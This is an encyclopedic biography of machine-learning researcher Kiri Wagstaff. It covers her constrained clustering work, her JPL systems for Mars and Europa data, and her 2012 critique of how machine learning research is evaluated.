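# Kiri Wagstaff: a career from Cornell and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to AI policy and teaching

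## Who is Kiri Wagstaff, and how did she train in both computer science and geology?

Kiri Lou Wagstaff is an American computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. She spent most of her career at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech manages for NASA, building systems that sort and filter data from space missions. Before that, in her doctoral thesis at Cornell University, she developed constrained clustering, which uses people's knowledge of a subject to guide software that groups similar things. She also has a master's degree in geology, which she earned while working at JPL, and another in library science.

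| Years | Place | Degree or role |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | University of Utah | B.S. in computer science |
| 1997–2002 | Cornell University | M.S. (2000) and Ph.D. (2002) in computer science, under Claire Cardie |
| 2002–2003 | Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory | Researcher in the Space Department |
| 2003–2022 | JPL | Machine learning researcher |
| 2008 | University of Southern California | M.S. in geological sciences |
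| 2017 | San Jose State University | Master of Library and Information Science |
| 2019– | Oregon State University | Instructor, and now adviser on AI to the university's libraries |
| 2023–2024 | US Senate | Adviser on AI |

Some accounts say Wagstaff spent 20 years at JPL and started at Oregon State in 2020. But in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) dates her time at JPL from 2003 to 2022 and her work at Oregon State from 2019. Oregon State University's *Kiri Wagstaff* page also gives 2019. The two jobs therefore overlapped for about three years.

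### Grouping without labels

Much of machine learning starts from labeled examples. Someone labels a few thousand photographs "crater" or "dune", and a program called a classifier adjusts itself until it can apply those labels to new photographs. Clustering programs instead use measurements of unlabeled items to divide them into groups, so that items in the same group resemble one another more than they resemble the rest.

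In her thesis, *Intelligent Clustering with Instance-Level Constraints*, Wagstaff (2002) pointed out that there are more than 2.4 quadrillion ways to sort 25 items into five groups. Clustering programs can't practically try every grouping, so they take shortcuts guided by a general notion of a good group, usually one that is compact and well separated from the others. She objected that this notion is often too vague or simply wrong for the problem at hand, and that a user who knew better had no way to correct it.

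She ran into the difficulty in work on human language. Noun phrase coreference is the task of deciding which phrases in a text refer to the same thing, such as "Mars" and "the Red Planet" in a news article. Cardie and Wagstaff (1999), in *Noun Phrase Coreference as Clustering*, treated this as a clustering problem, with one group for each thing the text mentions. Their program scored 53.6% on a standard set of news articles, where other systems had ranged from 40% to 65%. But they had written their linguistic knowledge into the program's measure of similarity, so it couldn't be used for other problems.

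Without such help, a general-purpose program called COBWEB did badly when Wagstaff ran it on a short passage about Mars exploration. She described each phrase by six features, such as its position, its main noun and whether it was singular or plural. COBWEB found three groups, but the right answer had 12. The program is biased toward few groups, and adding features would not necessarily have fixed that. A feature for the article would make two phrases that begin with "a" look more alike, yet "a cat" usually introduces a cat that the text has not mentioned before. In her other example, a census, a column for the spouse's name makes a married couple look *less* alike, since each partner has a different name in it. Features describe items one at a time, but she wanted to express knowledge about pairs.

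So she left the features unchanged and gave the program a separate list of constraints. A must-link constraint requires two items to be in the same group, and a cannot-link constraint requires them to be in different groups. Ten rules of thumb about English, together with their logical consequences, produced 111 constraints for the Mars passage. With these, a modified COBWEB found 12 groups and made one mistake, grouping "its" with "the Space Age" instead of the Soviet Union.

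Full news articles were harder. The constraints raised the standard score only from 43% to 44%. That score balances how many of the true links a program finds against how many of its links are true. Putting every phrase in an article into one group scored 47%. Wagstaff replied, fairly, that the score penalizes such lumping only lightly, and that her phrase-finding software had missed phrases involved in a fifth of the true links. On a separate set of practice articles, a stricter measure, which gives no credit for pairs correctly left apart, rose from 3.5% to 20.3%. The constraints helped, but the problem that prompted the thesis remained far from solved.

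### Constrained k-means, step by step

The next target was k-means, a simpler and very widely used method. The user chooses the number of groups, k. The program picks k starting centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until no item changes group. Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues (2001), in *Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge*, added constraints to this procedure and named the result COP-KMEANS:

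1. Work out what the constraints imply. If A must go with B, and B with C, then A must go with C. If A must go with B, and B cannot go with C, then A cannot go with C. (Two cannot-links in a row imply nothing.)
2. Choose k starting centres.
3. Take the items in turn and put each in the nearest group where it breaks no constraint. If there is no such group, stop and return an empty answer.
4. Move each centre to the average of its items.
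5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups settle.

Suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 4, 6 and 10, and the starting centres are at 0 and 10. Plain k-means assigns 4 to the first centre, which is 4 away rather than 6, and assigns 6 to the second, giving the clusters {0, 4} and {6, 10}. The centres then move to 2 and 8, no point changes cluster, and the procedure ends.

If 0 and 4 cannot share a group, the point 0 still goes to the first centre. The point 4 is also nearest to that centre, but 0 is already there, so 4 goes to the second, along with 6 and 10. The centres become 0 and about 6.7. On the next pass, 4 is closer to the second centre, so the groups {0} and {4, 6, 10} are now stable even without the constraint.

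Earlier clustering methods had also used constraints. Since the 1970s, for instance, statisticians had required groups to be contiguous. But as Wagstaff and colleagues noted, those methods could not keep two particular items apart, and they assumed that the constraining relation covered every item in the data.

### The experiments

The 2001 tests used six data sets whose correct groups were already known. The researchers drew pairs of items at random and used their true labels to mark each pair as a must-link or a cannot-link. They measured accuracy with the Rand index, the share of all pairs on which two groupings agree about whether the pair belongs together. The two groupings of 0, 4, 6 and 10 agree on three of six pairs, so 50% is a weak score.

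Overall accuracy was bound to rise because the constraints reveal part of the answer, so the researchers also measured accuracy on held-out items that no constraint involved, even indirectly.

| Data set (items) | No constraints | With constraints | Constraints alone | Held-out items, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases (47) | 87% | 99% | 48% | 98% |
| Mushrooms (50) | 69% | 96% | 73% | 82% |
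| Parts of speech (50) | 58% | 87% | 56% | 70% |
| Tic-tac-toe boards (100) | 51% | 92% | 80% | 56% |
| Iris flowers (150) | 84% | 98% | 66% | up 7 points |
| Wines (178) | 71% | 94% | 68% | slight gain |

The three smallest sets had 100 constraints each, iris had 400 and tic-tac-toe had 500. The held-out column is the most informative because it shows whether knowledge about some items improved the grouping of others. It did on soybeans but hardly did on tic-tac-toe, where most of the jump to 92% came directly from the constraints. Whether X has won depends on how the squares line up, so two boards can match on most squares and still have different winners.

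In all six tests, the constraints came from the known correct answers. Wagstaff ran a more realistic test on a problem from DaimlerChrysler's research centre in Palo Alto, where she spent the summer of 2000. The task was to find the lanes of a road from the GPS traces of cars driving along it. Receivers on the car roofs recorded a position about once a second. The constraints came from two common-sense rules: points from one pass by one car belong to the same lane unless the car changed lanes, and points at least four metres apart across the road belong to different lanes.

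Over 20 stretches of road, plain k-means averaged 58.0% and the constraints alone 50.4%. COP-KMEANS averaged 98.6%, with a perfect score on 17 stretches. It also chose the right number of lanes on every stretch but one, while plain k-means never did. The gap is mostly because k-means tends to form compact, round groups, and lanes are long and thin.

An older, simpler method that used only each point's sideways distance from the centreline did slightly better still, averaging 99.4%. Wagstaff and colleagues expected it to struggle where lanes merge or split, but all their data came from freeway stretches with a constant number of lanes, and the thesis a year later had no results from other roads. The experiment is good evidence that constraints can make an unsuitable algorithm work, but weaker evidence for using this approach to find lanes.

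### Where constraints fail

COP-KMEANS never breaks a constraint and never revises a placement within a pass, so it can fail even when a legal grouping exists. For example, if the points 0, 4, 6 and 10 must be split into two groups, and 4 may not share a group with either 0 or 10, then {0, 10} and {4, 6} is a legal grouping. But if the program places 0 first and 10 second, they go to different centres, and 4 cannot join either group. If it takes the points in the order 0, 4, 6, 10, the first pass succeeds.

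In her thesis, Wagstaff dealt with such dead ends by restarting from different random centres, which was enough in practice. The dead ends occurred most often with a middling number of constraints. An exhaustive search could be slow, because deciding whether any legal grouping exists is NP-complete, and computer scientists believe that no method can always solve such problems quickly. Sometimes no legal grouping exists. In *Constrained K-means Demonstration*, Wagstaff (2001) warned visitors to her online demo that if they over-constrained the points, nothing would happen when they clicked the button.

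Once Wagstaff was at JPL, she and her collaborators found a more surprising weakness, that correct constraints could make COP-KMEANS less accurate. *When is Constrained Clustering Beneficial, and Why?* (Wagstaff, Basu and Davidson, 2006) tested the algorithm with 100 different sets of 50 correct constraints on each of four data sets, always from the same starting centres. Accuracy on the iris data ranged from 82.2% to 93.4% depending on the constraints. *Measuring Constraint-Set Utility for Partitional Clustering Algorithms* (Davidson, Wagstaff and Basu, 2006) compared runs with and without constraints and found that between 26% and 38% of random sets of correct constraints, depending on the data, reduced accuracy. Earlier studies, including her own, had averaged results over many sets, and the average gain hid these losses. The losses matter in practice because a user usually has only one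 set.

The three researchers looked for ways to spot a bad set of constraints in advance. One measure, coherence, is lower when must-links and cannot-links pull the same region of the data in opposite directions. It is a weak filter, since discarding the less coherent half of the sets raised COP-KMEANS's average accuracy by at most a point on each data set.

The other measure is the share of constraints that a program violates when it runs without them. Davidson and colleagues called it "informativeness" and found that a high value usually helped. Wagstaff and colleagues called it "inconsistency" and found that accuracy fell as it rose, with a correlation of −0.80. The findings seem to conflict, probably because the correlation pools four data sets, and a hard data set will show both low accuracy and many violated constraints. Davidson and colleagues made their comparison within each data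 set, so it is the better guide to choosing constraints.

Wagstaff (2007) still listed how to judge a set of constraints before clustering as an open issue in the field. Van Craenendonck and Blockeel later compared several constrained clustering algorithms in *Limitations of Using Constraint Set Utility in Semi-Supervised Clustering* and again found that performance varied significantly with the data and the constraints.

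### Stromatolites and the geology degree

Wagstaff's Cornell thesis already included planetary science. For its last application, to Hubble Space Telescope observations of Mars, she built a version of k-means with "soft" constraints, which are preferences that the program may override. While at JPL, she completed a master's degree in geological sciences at the University of Southern California in December 2008. Her adviser was Frank Corsetti, and she gives the thesis title as *Biogenicity Analysis of Stromatolite Structures*, where "biogenicity" means origin in living things.

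Stromatolites are layered deposits of sediment, often shaped like domes, cones or columns. Microbes can build them by trapping and binding sediment, which would make them attractive to look for on Mars. But shape alone may not show whether life formed them. *Deciphering Biosignatures in Planetary Contexts* calls biology's role in forming them contentious, and *Are Stromatolites Reliable Biosignatures?* (2010) points to recent work in which similar structures formed without life.

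Wagstaff and Corsetti applied information theory to the question. A file that gzip can shrink a great deal without losing data contains a lot of repetition. Random noise hardly compresses, and complex structure falls in between. If life leaves a different kind of order in rock than chemistry and physics do, the difference might show up in how much a photograph of the rock compresses. Corsetti, Wagstaff and colleagues (2005), in *Compression Analysis and the Biogenic Modification of Abiogenic Substrates*, had already taken up the related problem of marks in rock that may or may not be trace fossils.

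Wagstaff and Corsetti (2008) studied stromatolites in *In Situ Assessment of Potential Biogenicity Using Image Analysis*. They took twelve measurements from each digital image: two compression ratios, entropy (the spread of brightness values), an energy ratio, and eight measures of texture based on which brightness values tend to occur near each other. They clustered Earth rocks and minerals of known properties on these measurements and used the result to classify new samples: two similar-looking Earth stromatolites, one biological and one not, and several rocks that the Mars Exploration Rovers had photographed.

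The analysis classified all but one of the Mars rocks as non-biological. It flagged the exception, a rock named Humphrey, for a closer look. Scientists had earlier found evidence of ancient flowing water in Humphrey, but this falls short of evidence for life, and a single pair of stromatolites is far too few to estimate how often the method errs. Wagstaff and Corsetti did not expect images alone to settle the question, and proposed the method as a quick first ranking so that a mission could save its slower chemical and isotopic tests for the most promising rocks.

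## What did she build at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and did it work?

At JPL, Wagstaff became a principal researcher in machine learning. She also helped plan commands for the Mars rover Opportunity as a tactical uplink lead, and served as technologist for the imaging archive of the Planetary Data System, NASA's public store of planetary data. In 2008, JPL gave her its Lew Allen Award, which is for people early in their careers. NASA gave her Exceptional Technology Achievement Medals in 2012 and 2020. The biography with her talk *Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery in Planetary and Space Science* lists both medals but not the reasons for them.

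How much her systems were used depended a good deal on where they had to run. Her software for data already on Earth went into regular use, and some simple programs ran on a satellite in Earth orbit. Her detectors for a spacecraft bound for Jupiter had mixed test results, and there is no public sign that the mission adopted them.

| System | Job | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and novelty detection | Pick out clear or unusual satellite images | Ran on the Earth Observing-1 satellite |
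| DEMUD | Find unusual items in a data set and explain each choice | Research tool, which scientists tested |
| Mars image classifiers | Let people search NASA's archive by what a picture shows | In public use since late 2016 |
| V-FASTR classifier | Weed out false detections of radio bursts | In use at the Very Long Baseline Array |
| Fresh-crater search | Find recent impacts anywhere on Mars | Ran on the global archive and found about 70 new craters |
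| Europa Clipper detectors | Spot heat, odd minerals and plumes | Tested on Earth only |

### A narrow link and a slow computer

A command from Earth can take 25 minutes to reach Mars and an hour to reach Jupiter, so engineers usually send a spacecraft a script of activities in advance. A script can't allow for events that nobody predicted, such as a dust devil or an eruption. Spacecraft can also collect much more data than they can send home. *Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest for the Europa Clipper* (Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for Europa Clipper, a NASA mission to an icy moon of Jupiter that probably has an ocean under its crust. The spacecraft will gather most of its data in the four hours around each close pass, then spend about ten days transmitting roughly 100 gigabits. One observation by its mineral-mapping instrument takes up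 527 megabits, and the team expected room for only three to eight per pass.

Onboard analysis software examines the data first and moves the most interesting observations to the front of the queue. But it has little computing power available. Jupiter's radiation can corrupt memory and reset a processor, so Europa Clipper uses a hardened processor that runs at 200 megahertz at most. Granat, Wagstaff and colleagues noted in *Simulating and Detecting Radiation-Induced Errors for Onboard Machine Learning* (2009) that hardened parts cost orders of magnitude more than desktop parts and lag years behind them in speed and size.

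Some of this work had already flown on Earth Observing-1, a satellite orbiting Earth. Lukas Mandrake of JPL led a project with Wagstaff, David Thompson and Umaa Rebbapragada that put a classifier on board to look for sulfur on glacial ice, a possible sign of life that might also appear on Europa. Wagstaff later led a project to add software that looked for unusual scenes and detected clouds, so that the satellite could send clear images first.

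### DEMUD: finding what nobody asked for

A sulfur detector is useful only to someone who already wants to find sulfur. For data sets whose contents are unknown, Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD*, proposed a program that keeps picking whatever least resembles the items it has already picked. Thompson was one of her co-authors. The name stands for Discovery through Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data, where "uninteresting" mostly means "already seen". It works in a loop:

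1. Summarize the items seen so far by their average, μ, and the few directions in which they vary most, U. (On the first round nothing has been seen, so the program summarizes the whole data set.)
2. Use the summary to reconstruct each remaining item x, as x̂ = UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ.
3. Pick the item with the largest distance between x and x̂.
4. Explain the pick by its residuals, the differences between x and x̂ on each measurement.
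5. Add the item to those already seen, update the summary and return to step 2.

A standard collection of 214 glass fragments shows how the explanations change as the loop runs. The first pick was a piece of container glass with 5.4 percentage points more potassium than the model predicted. The second was window glass with 9.2 points more calcium and 6.1 points less potassium than predicted. By then the model contained only the container glass, so the second explanation in effect described how the window glass differed from it. DEMUD found all six types of glass in eight picks. The best earlier method needed 15, and a person had to label each pick before the method could make the next.

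A harder test used an image of Mars from orbit, divided into 26,500 patches. Only 18 contained magnesite, a mineral that forms in the presence of water. DEMUD typically reached one on its fifth pick, while random selection took 1,472 picks and ranking patches by their distance from the average took 7,227. DEMUD's explanation was also useful, because the largest relevant residuals were at the two wavelengths that identify magnesite. The residual was small at a third wavelength that magnesite also absorbs, because the whole scene absorbs it.

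To test whether DEMUD's explanations help people, the researchers asked for help from a scientist on the team behind ChemCam, an instrument on the Curiosity rover that fires a laser at rocks and determines their composition from the resulting light. The scientist sorted 20 of DEMUD's picks from a set of laboratory spectra into eight types of rock and mineral, first without the explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 25% to 50%, compared with 13% for guessing. All of the improvement came in the first ten picks, where accuracy rose from 40% to 90%. The scientist got only one of the last ten right each time. Wagstaff and colleagues suggested that the early spectra might have been easier, that early explanations might highlight bigger differences, or that the scientist got tired. Practice may also have helped, since the scientist saw the same spectra twice. The result is encouraging,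 but the test involved only one person, who got five more answers right with the explanations.

In a blind rating, DEMUD's picks from the ChemCam data were only slightly more novel than random ones, probably because the set had just 110 spectra of eight types and random picks were already varied.

### Searching Mars by content

The Planetary Data System holds millions of images, and for a long time users could search them by date, instrument or location, but not by what they showed. Wagstaff, Steven Lu and others at JPL trained two classifiers to make searching by content possible, one for images from the HiRISE camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and one for images from Curiosity. *Mars Image Content Classification* (Wagstaff, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes improved versions of the classifiers and their first three years of public use.

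Labeled Mars images were scarce, so the team started with AlexNet, a neural network already trained on 1.2 million photographs of everyday things on Earth. They replaced its last layer and retrained the network on Mars images. Three trained volunteers labeled each image, and reviewers settled the cases where they disagreed, which in one round were about 30% of the images.

| | Orbital images | Rover images |
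|---|---|---|
| Labeled images | 10,815 | 2,900 |
| Categories | 8 | 19 |
| Accuracy of always guessing the commonest category | 81.1% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 92.8% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy when confidence is at least 90% | 96.7% | 90.3% |
| Images below that confidence | 20% | 51.8% |

The archive shows a label only when the classifier's confidence is at least 90%, so the confidence figures need to be accurate. Neural networks tend to produce figures that are too high. For the rover classifier, the team divided its raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and chose the constant that best fitted a separate set of images. This leaves the top category unchanged but can lower the confidence in it. Before the correction, 87.2% of the labels that passed the threshold were right and 36% of images had no label. Afterwards, 90.3% were right, but more than half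 the images had no label. The team accepted this because they thought users would rather miss some images than see wrong ones.

The overall accuracy doesn't show how poor the results were on some rare features. "Spiders" are patterns of troughs that probably form when jets of carbon dioxide burst through polar ice, and the orbital classifier confidently identified only one of the 42 in its test set. Those spiders looked so unlike the earlier examples that human labelers had trouble recognizing them too. The team trained the rover classifier on Curiosity's earlier images and tested it on later ones, which is a stricter test than mixing the dates. Its accuracy declined as Curiosity drove into new terrain.

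Across the full archive, the rover classifier ran on more than a million images and confidently labeled about 137,000, or one in eight. The orbital classifier found 29,608 features. Usage grew, though the paper gives 62,613 as both a number of searches and a number of visitors. Searches for "wheel" rose sharply in early 2019, most likely because someone had written a script. The usage figures are evidence that people used the system, but little evidence of what they learned from it, and the team was still looking for ways to find out.

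The team learned things from deployment that a fixed test would not have shown. The useful categories came from the people who needed them. Rover planners wanted to find pictures of Curiosity's wheels, which were wearing out faster than expected, and scientists then asked for layered rocks and mineral veins. Craters' share of the labels was nearly twice as high in the full archive as in the training data. One label per image was often too few, since a crater may contain a dark streak. The work won a deployed application award in 2021 from the conference on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence. Vasu, Lu and colleagues, including Wagstaff, later built a rover classifier that shows users the evidence for each label, and planned to replace the existing one with it (*Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2024).

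### Craters, radio bursts and galaxies

HiRISE takes detailed images but has covered only about 3% of Mars. Wagstaff, Gary Doran, the planetary scientist Ingrid Daubar and others therefore trained a classifier to look for new meteorite craters in blurrier images that cover the whole planet. In her slides for *How can AI and machine learning help answer scientific questions?*, Wagstaff (2026) estimated that a manual search would have taken 8.5 person-years without breaks. The classifier took a week on about 500 processors.

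They produced over a million candidates with a confidence of at least 99%, far too many to be real, so the team grouped them by place and time and checked the top 1,000 by hand. Only 90 were not impacts, but most of the others were old or had no earlier image to date them by. Sixty-nine were new discoveries, and 99 were recent craters that were already known. In 2025 Wagstaff and Doran were on a team that combined this kind of search with records from the seismometer on NASA's InSight lander. The images show where a crater formed, and the seismometer records when the ground shook. The team has matched 49 seismic events to visible impacts, which helps estimate how often meteorites strike that part of Mars.

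V-FASTR searches live data from the Very Long Baseline Array, a network of ten radio telescopes, for very brief radio pulses. Thompson and Wagstaff worked on it with astronomers including Randall Wayth. Most apparent pulses are false alarms, and a classifier removes many of them before people review the rest. Wagstaff (2020) explained in *Machine Learning for Discovery in Radio and Optical Astronomy Investigations* that the reviewers' decisions go back into the classifier each night, which improves its filtering the next day.

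With Rebbapragada and the cosmologist Eric Huff, she also looked for oddities among 12 million objects in the Dark Energy Survey, a map of the southern sky. Ten people had spent 31 months cleaning the catalog, but the software still flagged 538 objects they had not flagged. Wagstaff classed 71% of these as errors in the data or the modeling and 9% as normal. The other 20%, including a small galaxy that is forming stars unusually fast, might interest scientists.

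### Detectors for Europa

The team kept its methods for Europa Clipper simple, partly because more complex ones would not fit. When Bartels asked whether she was using deep learning, Wagstaff said it was "simply not possible" (*An Algorithm May Be the 1st Thing to See Europa Clipper's Coolest Discoveries*). The team had no Europa Clipper data, so it tested the methods on simulations and on images from other spacecraft.

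The hot-spot detector converts raw readings from a heat camera into rough temperatures and flags any pixel above 140 kelvin (−133 °C). In simulations, it could find a 170-kelvin patch that filled only a fifth of a pixel, or about 40 square kilometres from 50,000 kilometres away. The Galileo spacecraft could have missed hot spots of up to 100 square kilometres. However, the simulated hot spots were all circles, and the simulation left out noise from radiation.

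For minerals, the researchers compared DEMUD with RX, an established method that scores each pixel once by how unusual its spectrum is for the scene. They mixed the spectra of 12 minerals into real Galileo observations of Europa. RX did better on ten of the 12. DEMUD is good at making a varied series of selections, which didn't help here because the task was to find a single altered pixel. Dry minerals such as sulfur stood out at once. Minerals that contain water were harder to tell from the icy surface, and DEMUD did worse than random selection on one of them, ulexite.

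The plume detector fits a circle to the moon's edge, then checks the ring of sky just outside it for unusually bright sectors. In *Responsive Onboard Science for the Europa Clipper Mission*, Wagstaff, Blaney and colleagues tested it on 308 images of several planets and moons. It flagged 80% of the images with plumes and 36% of those without. If one image in 100 contained a plume, only about 2% of the flagged images would, which is not much better than no filter. But a false alarm only moves an image up the queue.

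Doran, Wagstaff and colleagues then tested whether the programs would run on the real hardware. For a follow-up paper also titled *Responsive Onboard Science for the Europa Clipper Mission*, they rewrote three of the programs in a leaner language, ran them on a processor like the spacecraft's, and flipped bits in simulated memory to imitate radiation. The hot-spot detector was fast and tolerated far more radiation damage than they expected at Jupiter. So did a detector for changes in the charged particles around the spacecraft. RX was not ready because it needed too much memory and about 35 minutes for one full observation, and the expected radiation could spoil its results. *Resource Consumption and Radiation Tolerance Assessment for Data Analysis Algorithms Onboard Spacecraft* (Doran, Daigavane and Wagstaff, 2022) turned these tests into a general procedure for judging onboard software.

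### Why a mission might still say no

When Bartels wrote about the project, the software was not a formal part of the mission. Doran and colleagues still described using it in flight as a goal. Gough (2026) recounts in *Slingshot Earth* that Europa Clipper launched in October 2024 and flew past Mars in March 2025. The spacecraft passed 3,228 kilometres above Earth on December 3, 2026, according to NASA (2026). It should reach Jupiter in 2030. Engineers can update its software modules separately, so there may still be time to add the detectors, but nothing public suggests a plan to do so.

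Wagstaff and colleagues had identified risk as the main factor in what missions will accept. They proposed running the detectors in a separate partition of the main computer, so that a fault could not disrupt other activities, and leaving them off for the first flyby so that scientists could check them on real data. They also argued that experts outside computer science were more likely to trust a temperature threshold or a fitted circle because they could see how it worked. Software used on the ground was easier to trust. A wrong label in the image archive wastes a few seconds, and people checked the crater candidates before counting any as discoveries. On a spacecraft, data that software ranks too low may never reach anyone who could notice the mistake.

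Missions do accept some onboard decisions. Other JPL researchers developed software that lets Curiosity pick rocks for its laser without waiting for instructions from Earth, in time the rover would otherwise spend idle. Wagstaff called this "bonus science basically for free", and it is probably easier to justify than changing which data a spacecraft sends home first.

Money is another obstacle. In *A Flight-Ready Software Platform for Deploying Science Autonomy Onboard Spacecraft*, Wronkiewicz, Doran, Mandrake and colleagues (2025) explain that research grants usually take a technology to level 3 on NASA's readiness scale, while major missions require level 5 before including it in a proposal. Reaching level 5 means building the whole system and testing it in a simulated environment, which most research budgets can't cover. They built a shared platform to close some of that gap, so that each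 new detector does not need its own software for storing results and ranking data.

Several people who worked on these projects first came to JPL as students. Rebbapragada was an intern in 2008 and Doran in 2012, and Wagstaff served on both their dissertation committees before they joined the laboratory. She also mentored Brian Bue, who went on to work there. Jake Lee worked with her for three summers (2017 to 2019) on explaining unusual images and classifying planetary ones, and later joined JPL. Ameya Daigavane, who spent two summers working on the charged-particle detector, went on to MIT.

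## How has she tried to change the way machine learning research is done and judged?

In June 2012, while on sabbatical from JPL, Wagstaff spoke to a plenary session of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Her paper, *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012), had no algorithms, theorems or experiments. In it, she argued that much of the field had lost touch with the problems that inspired it. She had no objection to theory, but she criticized work between theory and application, in which researchers invent an algorithm, show that it scores well on some data, and stop.

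### What she objected to

Researchers often compare methods on benchmark data sets, standard collections that anyone can download. Many of these come from an archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Shared data should make for fair comparisons, but Wagstaff pointed out that researchers split the data, tuned their programs and reported their results in different ways, so the numbers often weren't comparable. The results also rarely got back to the field that the data came from. Many people had competed to build the best classifier for irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. (Her own tests of constrained clustering had used both data sets.)

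Wagstaff reviewed 152 papers from ICML 2011, of which 148 included experiments. Of those 148, 57 used synthetic data, 55 used UCI data, and 34 used only synthetic data, UCI data, or both. Only one interpreted its results in the context of the original problem.

She was just as critical of how researchers measured performance. Accuracy is the share of items that a classifier labels correctly. An accuracy of 80% might be good enough for identifying irises, but 99% might be too low for deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. The kind of mistake matters too. Mistaking ten edible mushrooms out of a thousand for poisonous ones wastes food, while mistaking ten poisonous ones for edible could be fatal, yet accuracy is 99% in both cases. An average over many data sets, or a gain of two percentage points, therefore means little until someone works out its practical value in each case. Tests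 of statistical significance don't measure that value, because a difference can be real and still not matter in practice.

Even useful results often went unused. To make a difference, researchers have to find a problem, decide what data to collect, choose and test a method, interpret the results with experts in the subject, share them with others in that field, and persuade people to use the system. Reviewers gave credit mainly for the middle steps, so researchers had little reason to do the rest.

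Wagstaff proposed that machine learning researchers report lives, money or time saved as well as accuracy, and choose problems partly by how many people a solution would help. She also suggested that subject experts who had taken no part in the work could publish short comments on its value. One example she gave of work to follow was a system for detecting when a baby is short of oxygen during labor. Its developers reported that it could have caught half the cases early enough to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5%. They had worked with doctors and were moving on to clinical trials.

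She also set the field six "Impact Challenges":

1. A law or legal decision that relies on a machine learning analysis.
2. $100 million saved through better decisions.
3. A conflict between nations averted by high-quality translation.
4. A 50% reduction in cybersecurity break-ins.
5. A human life saved by a diagnosis or treatment that a system recommended.
6. A 10% improvement in one country's Human Development Index, a measure that combines health, education and income.

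None of these requires a machine to outperform a person. She wrote that a neighbor who runs two miles to fetch a doctor for a sick child doesn't have to run at Olympic speed.

She expected three obstacles. The first was jargon, which shuts out people who might use a method, so she suggested plainer terms, such as "choosing simpler models" for "regularization". The second was risk. People are wary even of a machine that makes mistakes no more often than a person, because it may be unclear who is to blame for a mistake or who will maintain the system. The third was complexity, since setting up a working system and keeping it running usually took someone with a doctorate.

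### How well the argument holds up

Her count is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers one conference in one year, so it can't show that the field was getting worse. It also implies that 114 of the 148 papers used at least some data that was neither synthetic nor from UCI. Her finding that only one paper interpreted its results is more striking, but she didn't explain what counted as interpretation.

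Neil Lawrence, a researcher who heard the talk, was not surprised that 34 papers at a conference about methods used only such data. In *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012), he compared the field to engine building and argued that Wagstaff was in effect blaming engine builders for not delivering cars. A test rig can measure an engine's power but not how a family car will drive, and he thought MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, was informative in the same limited way.

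Later events supported Lawrence on one point. A few months after the talk, a network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs, and helped start the boom in deep learning. Wagstaff's team later adapted AlexNet for its Mars images.

Benchmarks have also proved fairly good at ranking methods. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites work in which researchers collected new test data for image benchmarks. The models' accuracy shifted, but their relative progress largely held. A review of over 100 Kaggle competitions found little sign that entrants had tuned their programs to quirks of the test data. However, *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) says that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data.

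Wagstaff's better point was that even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether the gap between first and second place matters. Lawrence replied that researchers often understand the requirements well enough without building the whole system. That may be true of speed and storage, but the mushroom example suggests that it isn't always true of accuracy. Despite her criticism of benchmarks, Wagstaff has since helped create three, made up of handwritten ZIP codes, check amounts and clock times. On these, a program can use knowledge of the task, such as the fact that no clock reads 9:75.

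Braun (2012), in *Is Machine Learning Losing Impact?*, objected to the count for a different reason. Applied researchers eventually publish in the journals of the field they work in, so machine learning conferences are a poor measure of how much applied work exists. He also defended abstraction, because it lets people carry methods from one subject to another. But he agreed that too few lessons from applications came back to machine learning, since applied papers were hard to publish at those conferences. Wagstaff took a milder position in a comment on his post than in her paper, which had called for "a fundamental change". She said that not everyone needed to do applied work, as long as the field knew how much effort it took and what had succeeded.

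Twelve years later, Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues still described the same barriers in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024). They wrote that reviewers tend to dismiss applied papers as too narrow or too simple, or ask for tests on familiar benchmarks that have little to do with the problem. Reviewers also say, surprisingly often, that if the method worked so well, someone would already have done it.

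Rolnick and colleagues gave more credit to methods research than Wagstaff had, and argued that the field needs both kinds. They also had better examples of what applied work gives back. Researchers developed one type of neural network to solve equations for fluid flow, and others now use it on climate data and to predict the properties of materials. In many problems with satellite images, an older and simpler method called a random forest beats highly regarded vision networks. (One of the authors, Hannah Kerner, had worked with Wagstaff on Mars images, so the agreement isn't entirely independent.)

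Researchers still seldom measure impact. In the neighboring field of language processing, *How Good Is NLP?* (2021) counted 89 papers with a clear social benefit among 570 at a major conference, although one person made all the judgments. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers in that field very rarely measure real-world impact. To show why this matters, it cites language models that handled health questions well when researchers gave them the full scenario but did much worse when real people described the problem in their own words. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes a school that uses predictions to decide which students get extra help with an exam. The predictions can be accurate and still ignore how much each student would gain from passing.

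This lack of measurement makes it hard to tell whether the six challenges have been met. The first claim of success came before Wagstaff had given her talk, when Cheng Soon Ong wrote in *Machine Learning already matters* (2012) that a website recommending HIV treatments "solves" the fifth challenge. He described a real system but didn't document any life it had saved.

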